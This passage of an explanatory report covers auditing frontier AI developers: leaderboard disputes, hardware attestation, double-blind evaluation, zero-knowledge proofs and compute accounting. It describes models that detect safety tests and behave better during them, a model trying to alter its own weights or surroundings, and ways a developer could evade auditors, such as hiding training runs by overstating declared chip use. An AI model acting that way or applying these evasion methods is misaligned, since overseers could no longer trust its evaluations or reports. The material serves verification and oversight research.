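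The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that any provider may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It also says there is no evidence that the rankings would change, because the scores that Singh and colleagues compared fell within each other's margins of error. The operators' strongest point is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start fades. In Arena's *Our Response*, they promised that if more than 10 models had been privately tested in parallel, they would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply, in which the operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. He objected that this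 left out the main complaint, that companies could try dozens of models and quietly drop the ones they didn't release.

This was selective disclosure to the public. The operators knew about the private tests and allowed them, and there was no auditor for Meta to deceive. A later admission goes somewhat further. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was openly critical of Meta and was leaving after more than a decade to start a company, but the statement is specific and concerns LeCun's own employer. It is still about published test scores, not evidence given to an auditor.

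Neither episode is a case of a frontier developer deceiving an auditor. Brundage and colleagues do not describe one either, and argue from incentives and the record of other industries. The lack of an example weakens the argument for the presumption, though a clean record would be weak evidence of honesty at this stage. Few audits have taken place, and Brundage and colleagues place the first ones only at AAL-1, so the auditors would probably have missed a lie.

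### Objections to the presumption

**The law already punishes lying.** Volkswagen broke several laws that were in force throughout the scheme. It agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Two earlier settlements came to $15.7 billion, which brought the total to about $20 billion. The Justice Department also charged six executives and employees. Yet those laws did not prevent the deception. On a crude calculation, concealment pays when

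G > pL,

where G is the gain, L is the loss if somebody finds out and p is the chance that they will. With a loss of $20 billion and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost is only $1 billion. An audit that can detect concealment raises p, so it makes existing penalties more effective. Penalties help auditors in turn, because employees who might go to prison have a reason to refuse to take part.

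*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to check their claims. The law therefore does not rely on companies' honesty alone. Such a law could require more verification for the most important claims.

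**Suspicion may end voluntary cooperation.** Developers decide whether to admit outside evaluators, and one that feels accused can refuse. Brundage and colleagues reply with the example of penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems and then works with them to fix the weaknesses. They also propose letting companies correct factual errors in draft findings and take disputes to arbitration. These proposals are sensible, but the analogy is imperfect because a company and its penetration testers both want to keep intruders out, whereas a dishonest executive wants to hide what an auditor is trying to find. The objection is therefore strong while auditing remains voluntary. It would be much weaker if governments required audits, or refused to buy from companies without them, because developers could no longer refuse scrutiny without consequences.

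**Deep access creates risks of its own.** Each auditor who can read a developer's secrets is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and an auditor with several clients holds the secrets of competitors. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. To reduce these risks, auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored computers and divide sensitive material among themselves. But the more they divide it, the less protection AAL-3 gets from having one honest auditor among several.

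Staff would also have to spend time on interviews and requests for records, and people who know that auditors can read their messages about safety may write less candidly. That would damage the company's own safety work as well as the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small companies might abandon a product launch because they cannot manage even a basic audit. These drawbacks are a good reason to confine the presumption to a few claims, such as those about undisclosed training, and to use lighter methods for the rest.

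**A high grade may create false confidence.** Financial auditing has long had an "expectations gap" between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a developer has a hidden training run. If auditors would catch nine out of ten such runs, a clean report reduces that chance to about 0.2 per cent. If they would catch only half, it is still about 1 per cent. A reader who wrongly believed the grade meant nine in ten would underestimate the risk by a factor of five, and a developer that had fooled the auditors would have a certificate to show critics.

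Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. They conclude that an audit scheme must either state that it does not cover some kinds of deception or invest in unusually deep access and testing, with strong penalties for misrepresentation. This answers the objection only if somebody also tests the auditors, for example by staging a hidden run and seeing whether they find it.

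*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An AAL-4 audit of the wrong claim would have the same fault and cost far more.

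Governments may be better investigators than private auditors because they can compel testimony, seize documents and prosecute. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors to do most of the work, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to pay for and keep the necessary experts, and that putting all oversight in one institution concentrates power and makes politically motivated investigations more likely. Their model is financial auditing, in which private firms audit companies and a public body sets standards and punishes bad auditors. Because private auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they audit pays them, Brundage and colleagues suggest considering alternatives, such as payment by insurers or from a fund run by a regulator.

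The Volkswagen case supports dividing the work between private auditors and government. University researchers working for a non-profit group found the discrepancy, regulators pursued it, and criminal investigators established who had done what. A private audit team could similarly discover that our developer's chips had done a great deal of unexplained work, but if the company refused to explain it, the team could not force open the records. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason. The team could then deny the company a clean report, but finding out what the chips had been doing might still take a government.

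## Can hardware prove what a developer ran?

Many recent processors can sign statements about which software they are running, which is called hardware attestation. A dishonest developer can rewrite its own logs, but it cannot easily forge these statements if nobody at the company has ever held the signing key. Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who process confidential data on rented computers. AAL-4 requires it because a company that ran the wrong software should be unable to produce the right signature. How strong this evidence is depends on what the auditors know about the software and who has had access to the chip.

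### How attestation works

Suppose our developer tells its auditors that a server only answers customers' questions and never trains models. The auditors have read the program that the server is supposed to run and found nothing in it that could train a model. They still need to know whether the server is running that program.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Nobody should be able to produce such a signature without the private key, which should never leave the chip.

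When the server starts, it loads its software in layers, beginning with low-level firmware and ending with the program itself. Before each layer runs, the layer below computes its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip then updates a protected register according to the rule

new value = H(old value, H(layer)),

where H is the function that computes hashes. Software cannot write to the register in any other way, so a layer that loads late cannot erase the trace of one that loaded earlier. Engineers call the final value the measurement, and it depends on every layer and on their order.

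The auditors then send the server a random number. The chip puts this number and the measurement into a short report and signs it. Without the random number, the developer could save a report from when the server was running the approved program and resend it whenever anybody asked.

Finally, the auditors check the signature and compare the measurement with an approved value. They can calculate that value themselves if they have the source code and the build process always turns it into exactly the same program. Without a reproducible build, an outsider can tell that the server is running some fixed program but not which one (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

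Many of these chips also provide a secure enclave. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so whoever runs the server can't read it. The chip does this with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Attestation lets outsiders check which program is inside. The signed report can also include a public key that the enclave has just generated, so the auditors can encrypt a file that only the measured program can open.

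### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows that a particular program loaded on a genuine chip at about the time the auditors asked, but not that the program is harmless. In Volkswagen's diesel cars, a single program contained both the clean test mode and the dirty road mode, so a chip attesting to it would have signed the same measurement in the laboratory and on the road. Auditors still have to read the code or rely on somebody who has. They learn even less from a hash of a model's weights, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior by reading its weights.

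The measurement may also miss something important, which Gloria Z (2026) considers perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A setting that the measurement does not cover can change what the software does without changing the report. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI. The measurement also describes the software only at launch, so it does not show changes made by somebody who later exploits a flaw in the operating system to alter the program while it runs.

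An attestation report also does not rule out other machines. The server's operator could start a second virtual machine (a simulated computer sharing the same hardware) beside the approved one, or own another server and not disclose it.

A chip's report on the software it ran cannot prove that the chip is sound, because the chip produced the report. Anyone who obtains a leaked signing key can sign a report about software that never ran. A manufacturer could do the same by certifying a key that belongs to no chip. Gloria Z calls the origin of these keys the hardest part of the technology to accept, because a few companies, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, generate them.

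Even with these gaps, attestation can answer some useful questions. According to a recap of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, held in May, it is technically feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could use such a proof to check that customers are getting the version that outsiders tested.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

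The most advanced public trial of enclaves for AI testing took place in the summer of 2026. It addressed a problem with all outside testing of private models. If an evaluator sends its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them, and they may end up in its next model's training data. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but developers guard their weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep its test secret.

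Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had found a way around the problem. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google calls "frontier class", though it was a small, cheap model from the previous year and probably fell outside the AAL scheme's definition of a frontier system. The trial was still meaningful because the model's weights were real trade secrets.

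One of the two evaluations, by AVERI, the institute that Brundage co-founded, used questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered topics such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The other evaluation, by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used the institute's own private questions to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the non-profit's PySyft software managed the submission, approval and running of each party's code, that the evaluators could not see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

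The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, using an Intel processor with encrypted memory and a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that does most AI computing. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, each party first asks the enclave for a signed measurement and checks it. Each then uploads its code and confidential files over an encrypted connection, and nothing runs until both have approved all the code. The enclave releases the results only to the recipients the parties chose. The party that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it. In AVERI's evaluation, AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff graded the answers.

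#### Approving code that neither side could fully read

The code that runs a model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades the answers. So each party could black out parts of its code before the other approved it, provided that those parts used only functions on an agreed list. These functions do things like adding two arrays of numbers and cannot send data over a network. An evaluator can therefore approve a blacked-out passage without knowing what it calculates, because the passage cannot leak the questions from the enclave.

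This protects secrets, but it does much less to show that the calculation has not been rigged. Using only permitted arithmetic, a developer could make the model behave better whenever a question looked like a safety test, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Neither the list of permitted operations nor attestation would reveal this. The pilot was also not designed to show that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google used to serve its customers.

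#### What the pilot published and what it cost

The participants published their method, showing that such a test is possible, but did not publish a safety score for Gemini. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest that relays AVERI's account, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and accepted no payment for the work.

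Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent. That figure comes from Nvidia's 2023 description of the H100, and the pilot did not measure it again. They say the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

An earlier trial supports this. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Neither side risked any secrets, because GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. Preparing and approving the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about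 4 per cent of the total. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which no company would accept for its best model. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets on both sides and added a way to hide code.

#### Where Google remained in the chain

Trask and colleagues all work for organisations that took part, but they openly acknowledge three weaknesses. The first is that Gemini's software still contained some of Google's proprietary code, which nobody outside Google could fully inspect or check against the agreed list of functions. Rewriting the software to use only open-source components would have been too much work. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

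The operating system inside the enclave is another weakness. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce it to confirm that the measurement matches the published code.

The participants also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, so AVERI depended on Google to check whether Google's own cloud was running the approved software.

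None of this suggests that Google cheated, but an auditor who presumes deception has to consider what a dishonest Google could have done, and Google controlled each of the weak points. An insurer might reasonably be satisfied with the pilot's assurances, since Google would have risked a great deal to steal a few test questions. But a rival government would want someone other than Google to build the operating system and verify the report.

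Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day help contain very capable models during testing. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights or its surroundings, the measurement would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. That would require the chip to keep measuring the software as it ran, because a measurement taken only at launch would not reflect later changes.

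### Linking an audit to the model people use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme to show customers that the model answering them is the one auditors tested. The auditor's test and the developer's model go into an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer asks a question, the model answers from another enclave, which first checks that the model's weights match the hash in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement showing that it came from the audited model.

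A scheme like this would have settled one complaint about Chatbot Arena, that readers had no guarantee the version on the leaderboard was the one they could use. It would not catch a model that recognised tests and behaved differently during them, because the same model would be running in testing and in use.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model made by Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave could not use a GPU and had limited memory, so they compressed the model and ran it on an ordinary processor. They compared this setup with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

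| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The prototype cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the price, but much more of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but their own prices show that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expected that a version using a GPU with enclave support might reduce the overhead to about five times. It could be far lower for models that fit on one chip if Nvidia's figure for the H100 holds up in practice. Larger models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues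 name encrypted clusters as their next milestone.

The prototype requires trust in Amazon, which both made the enclave technology and ran the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model and the test questions.

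The same technology can assure a developer about its auditor. *Auditor in a box* (2026) proposes running an open-source AI model inside an enclave to examine a company's practices on an outside auditor's behalf. Both sides could confirm which model was used and that it did not come from the company under audit. An open model may investigate less well than the developer's own best system, but it would avoid the shared blind spots that Ghanem and Al-Bander warn about.

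### When the suspect owns the machine

Manufacturers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and do not want it to read their data. Trask and colleagues explain that, in that setting, the cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to break the protection. A customer can reasonably consider that unlikely. Cloud companies also have commercial reasons to guard their hardware against their own rogue employees.

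The developer owns the servers, keeps them in its own buildings, employs the guards, and would gain from a false report. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial enclaves, so auditors who presume deception have to assume that a rich company might manage it too. The argument that an attack would require collusion with the operator no longer reassures them, because the operator is the suspect. A developer that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, is also in effect the manufacturer.

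An honest company can almost always produce a valid report, so the likelihood ratio introduced earlier depends mainly on how often a cheating company could produce one too. If the chance is 1 in 100, a valid report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 100, but if it is 1 in 5, by only about 5. Nobody has good figures for this chance, but it must be higher for somebody who can take the server apart than for somebody who rents it.

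*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for rival states to rely on. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly got around leading companies' protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security technologies. Academics interviewed for the report said chip companies rarely invite the best security laboratories to attack their products. Manufacturers must also trade speed against security, and they usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip is made. Fixing a flaw may therefore require replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

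However, a long list of discovered flaws can be a good sign. Gloria Z points out that every complex system has bugs and that a high number does not prove the approach is unsound. Some protections have clearly improved. In the early 2010s hobbyists routinely bypassed the security of iPhones, but by the time of the report the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for years. But iPhones show only that a company can keep its customers out if it wants to. Auditors would need chips that are secure against the company that owns them, and sometimes against the company that designed them.

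### Taking chips apart

One remedy is to examine a random sample of the developer's chips. Inspectors would strip away each chip's layers one at a time, destroying the chip, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. They would then compare the images with the design the manufacturer had disclosed. The chip industry already uses these techniques to investigate failures and gather evidence in intellectual property disputes.

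The sampling arithmetic is the same as for an auditor rechecking log entries. If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, inspectors would need to examine 299 for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $9 million. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, they would need 2,995, at a cost of about $90 million. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine.

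The number of chips auditors should sample depends on the claim they are checking. Each chip signs with its own key, so auditors who keep a list of the keys should notice if one key is used for many servers. A developer hiding a very large training run would therefore need many altered chips, and a sample of a few hundred would probably include at least one. But a single altered chip might be enough to steal an evaluator's questions, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

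Inspecting chips is also slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by examining a different layer on each of many chips at once. That works well if the manufacturer has built the same flaw into every chip, but if the owner has altered only a few, inspectors will probably examine the wrong layer of those. They could instead examine only the small part of each chip that handles security. Either way, the developer might tamper with the remaining chips after the inspection, so inspectors would also need seals or cameras.

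### Designs that outsiders can check

Comparing a chip with its design does not reveal whether the design itself contains a back door, and manufacturers normally keep designs secret. Several projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, now publish designs for security chips or for the security components of larger chips. Gloria Z notes that some are used in commercial products, such as Chromebooks. Anyone can study an open design, and inspectors can check sampled chips against it.

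Engineers can go further with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design always meets a precise specification, such as that no sequence of instructions can make the signing key leave the chip. Unlike ordinary testing, a proof covers every possible sequence. Proofs take a lot of skilled work, though AI systems that write machine-checked proofs should reduce it, and an entire AI chip would be very hard to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends concentrating on a small, dedicated security module. Leading AI chips, such as Nvidia's, lacked one when the paper appeared in 2025.

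Similar reasoning applies to the software that attestation measures. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. The operating system seL4, published in 2009, is a precedent for proving such software correct.

A proof that a security module meets its specification is useful only if the specification is sound, and it covers the module's design rather than the chip in the server. A dishonest manufacturer could include a perfect security module in a chip but have another part run the computation outside the module's control. Inspectors would have to confirm that the module was connected to the rest of the chip and controlled what ran on it.

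### Sealing the chip in a box

Adding security to an AI chip can slow the chip down or delay its release. One alternative is to put the checking in a separate device, which a different team could design. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is the best-known proposal of this kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the AI chip's work, encrypt the data passing in and out, and sign statements about what the chip did. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could exchange authenticated messages, so thousands of them could support one statement about a job spread across a whole data centre.

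The enclosure is meant to prevent tampering by a suspected developer who owns the machine. If anybody tried to open it, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped the secrets from both chips, including the signing key. The owner would then have a chip that could no longer sign anything, and auditors would see the missing signature. In a stricter version, the mechanism would also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip.

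*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends that the processor and the enclosure work independently, partly so that separate parties can design and make them. The processor should resist an attacker who gets through the enclosure. It also needs a reliable clock, because an owner who could reset the date could evade any time-based rule, such as a monthly limit on computing.

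Auditors would need to decide how to interpret a wiped chip, because enclosures would sometimes fail by accident and a dishonest developer could blame its tampering on a power surge or a clumsy technician. One failure among 10,000 chips would be weak evidence of tampering, but the developer would need to explain a cluster of failures in a single building. Allowing some failures would let a dishonest developer hide a little tampering, but without that allowance an ordinary fault could make an honest developer fail its audit.

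The proposal also carries political risks. Some versions would let the device block work that breaks agreed rules, and whoever controls the rules could use the device against its owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions requiring several parties to approve any block.

FlexHEG is attractive because officials could choose the rules after the devices were in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls strong versions "highly desirable" for this reason, and expects the main difficulties to be FlexHEG's two essential parts, the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure. It estimated in June 2025 that tamper-evident chips, which would reveal interference but not prevent it, were one to five years away.

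### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. A developer could use one to show that a particular model gave a particular answer to a particular question, while keeping the model's weights secret. The auditor does not need to trust the developer's chips, because a false statement would fail the check whichever machine produced it.

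Many proof systems work roughly as follows. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It then writes out the whole calculation as a table of numbers, in which each row follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It turns the table into polynomials, which are formulas like 3x² + 2x + 1 with far more terms, and commits to those too. A certain equation between the polynomials holds for every value of x if every row obeys the rules, but if even one row breaks a rule, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials.

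Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can have the same value at no more than d points. The auditor therefore needs to test the equation only at a random point, chosen after the developer has made its commitments. If d is a billion and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most

10⁹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so the auditor learns nothing about the weights from the values it sees. The auditor has to trust the cryptography behind the commitments, and AAL-4 allows this trust when the algorithms are well studied.

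Checking a proof can be quick, but producing one takes a very large amount of computation. AI chips work with rounded numbers, which the developer must translate into exact arithmetic, and every step of the calculation then needs extra cryptographic work. In June 2026, Gloria Z put the slowdown at "several orders of magnitude", and Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. At a 1,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than half an hour, and proving a 90-day training run on the same chips would take about 246 years.

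Auditors could reduce the computing required by asking for proofs of only a few answers. The developer would commit to every answer as it was produced, and the auditors would later pick some at random. With the same slowdown, proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 10 per cent to the developer's computing. If 1 per cent of answers secretly came from a different model, a random sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for it.

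This could make zero-knowledge proofs practical for showing which model customers are using well before they are practical for proving how a company trained it. The proofs would not show that the model was safe. They also would not reveal a hidden training run, because they cover only calculations the developer has committed to.

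## How could auditors tell that nothing has been left out?

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can confirm that the records a developer hands over are genuine, but not that the developer has handed over every record. Evidence is complete when the auditors have seen everything that could change their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of getting complete evidence the completeness problem, and count it among the main obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4.

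The missing item may be as small as a USB stick of stolen weights, or one changed line in a settings file that switches off a safety filter. Either could invalidate the results of months of careful testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to be highly confident about a company's risks after studying one of its AI systems in isolation.

Auditors cannot search everywhere for something that may not exist, so they need a total to check the records against. A stocktaker who knows how many crates entered and left a warehouse can work out how many should remain and notice if any are missing. For AI developers, the most promising total is the amount of computation their chips could have done.

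### Why count chips?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. The chips are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make, so auditors can count them, which they cannot do with files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers whether auditors might track electricity, data or algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a developer could easily hide them.

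*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential plan of this kind. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a large stock in secret. Later proposals use different tools but divide the work in much the same way.

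AAL-3 depends on this kind of systematic tracking, known as compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues think is technically hard to do well.

### Balancing the account

The developer declares every chip it owns or rents and records what each one did. The auditors then match this work to declared uses and investigate any work that doesn't match.

Suppose our developer declares 100,000 chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Over 90 days they could run for 216 million chip-hours, and the company accounts for them like this:

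| Use during the quarter | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training declared models | 80 |
| Answering customers | 95 |
| Research experiments | 25 |
| Idle, broken or under maintenance | 12 |
| Unexplained | 4 |
| Total | 216 |

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the 4 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

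Whether the unexplained hours matter depends on the agreed threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 69 million chip-hours, nearly a third of the fleet's capacity for the quarter, so the unexplained hours are far too few to hide one. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 7 million. One quarter's unexplained hours are still too few to hide such a run, but the same number in the next quarter would bring the total to 8 million. The auditors would therefore have to carry unexplained hours forward from one quarter to the next.

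A careful cheat would exaggerate the declared uses so that they left no gap. Suppose the developer says that its chips ran at 30 per cent of their maximum speed while answering customers, when they actually ran at 40 per cent. The work would then have taken 71 million hours rather than 95 million, which frees 24 million hours for something else. That is six times the visible gap, and enough for a run of more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding up the developer's figures would not expose this, so the auditors have to know how long the declared work should have taken.

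Auditors will never know exactly how much computation the fleet's declared work takes, because real workloads vary and research code is often wasteful. If they can estimate it only to within 5 per cent, they cannot rule out a hidden run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For a company with a million chips, the same margin could hide a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. As fleets grow, auditors must make more precise estimates to keep catching runs of the same size.

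*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both the owners and the users of large clusters make declarations. Auditors could then compare the chips a cloud company says it rented out with the chips a developer says it rented. This would expose a developer that left out a contract, unless the cloud company was colluding with it.

When a gap remains, auditors can tell from its size how much they do not know, but not why the gap exists. The same paper suggests first requesting an explanation, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, if necessary, a demand to pause the cluster. An auditor under a private contract could manage the early steps but probably could not enforce a pause.

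### Re-running the declared work

Auditors can test an entry in the account by repeating some of the work. In each small step of training, the chips process a batch of data and adjust the model's weights. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. To offer proof of training, the developer commits to its checkpoints, data and code before it learns which parts the auditors will check. The auditors choose a stretch of the run at random, load the checkpoint saved at its start, repeat the training on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

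If the run has 1,000 stretches, re-running 10 of them takes about 1 per cent of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is nearly 700,000 chip-hours, or about 320 chips working for a quarter. The sample would also probably miss small deceptions. If the developer had lied about the data in 10 of the 1,000 stretches, the auditors would have only about a 10 per cent chance of picking any of them.

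Re-running is much better at catching an invented training run, which a developer might put in the account to cover hidden work. But a developer might be able to construct a series of checkpoints that pass the comparison without doing the training it describes. One defence is to make the developer fix its random starting numbers in advance, so that it cannot choose convenient ones afterwards. Another relies on a model briefly performing unusually well on data it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the developer says it used, the auditors should doubt the declaration. Researchers who tested such defences in 2023 caught every attack that others had published by then, but this does not show how well the defences would work against a new one.

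The auditors can also time the re-run. If it takes 70 hours on the same type and number of chips and the developer declared 100, the developer would need to account for the other 30 hours.

### Gathering evidence from outside the chip

All of this relies on records, and a developer that controls its chips may control what they record. Separate devices could provide evidence that does not come from the chips.

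A network tap is a device that copies data as it travels between machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes taps that log a random sample of the data passing between groups of servers, between single servers or possibly between individual chips. Chips that train one large model together must keep exchanging their results, often across thousands of servers, while chips that answer customers usually work in much smaller groups. The developer would therefore need to explain heavy traffic across a whole cluster that supposedly only serves customers.

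Analog sensors measure physical quantities, such as a chip's power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Auditors would use them to look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the declared work requires, and patterns over time that do not fit that work. Software running on a chip cannot edit the readings of a power meter outside it. But the readings are imprecise, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that small jobs could go undetected within their margin of error. Taps give much more detail, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

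With either device, the developer may fear that it is being spied on, and the auditors may fear that the developer has tampered with the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides should agree on one simple, published design and take apart a random sample of devices, and that the developer should physically limit how much data a device can send out.

### A design for rivals who trust neither the chips nor each other

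*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2026, combines several of these tools into one system for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. The prover, the side under inspection, may be a government acting together with all of its companies. The verifier may want to use the inspection to steal the prover's models and customer data. Cankaya assumes that both sides have the best hackers in the world.

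Neither side would trust a complex chip that the other had supplied, and Cankaya doubts that they could agree on one that both would trust. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that inspectors would be very unlikely to notice even with an electron microscope. The system therefore relies on each side's own simple devices and on parts that both can inspect, such as glass fibres.

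Cankaya assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden, which helps the verifier. Unlike an open attacker, who can try as often as it likes, a secret one is exposed the first time somebody notices. The verifier therefore only needs to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, rather than impossible.

#### Capturing the evidence

The prover's servers sit in sealed groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, and each group communicates with the outside world through a monitored link. A tap on the link hashes every bundle of data that passes, without interpreting the contents, and only the hashes leave the building. A fused glass splitter sends the same stream of hashes to both sides, and the prover recalculates them from its own copy of the data to check that the tap is not leaking secrets. The prover keeps the data, or the means to reproduce them exactly, and may write an index of which job each set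 of hashes belongs to.

The hashes commit the prover to what passed through the link, including anything it did not want to declare. The system is therefore more useful against omissions than a log, which the prover could choose not to write.

#### Checking a sample

The verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The prover feeds the data into a small cluster inside its own data centre. The cluster's only network connections are tightly controlled links to the two sides, and it contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer checks that the data match the hashes, runs the computation again and tests whether it followed the agreed rules. A result leaves the cluster only if all the computers get the same one, and normally it shows only that the checks found no problem with the sampled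 hashes.

Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for anybody to trust fully. Each side's simple device therefore gives a fast chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, and compares the chip's output with the claimed one itself, so that a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match.

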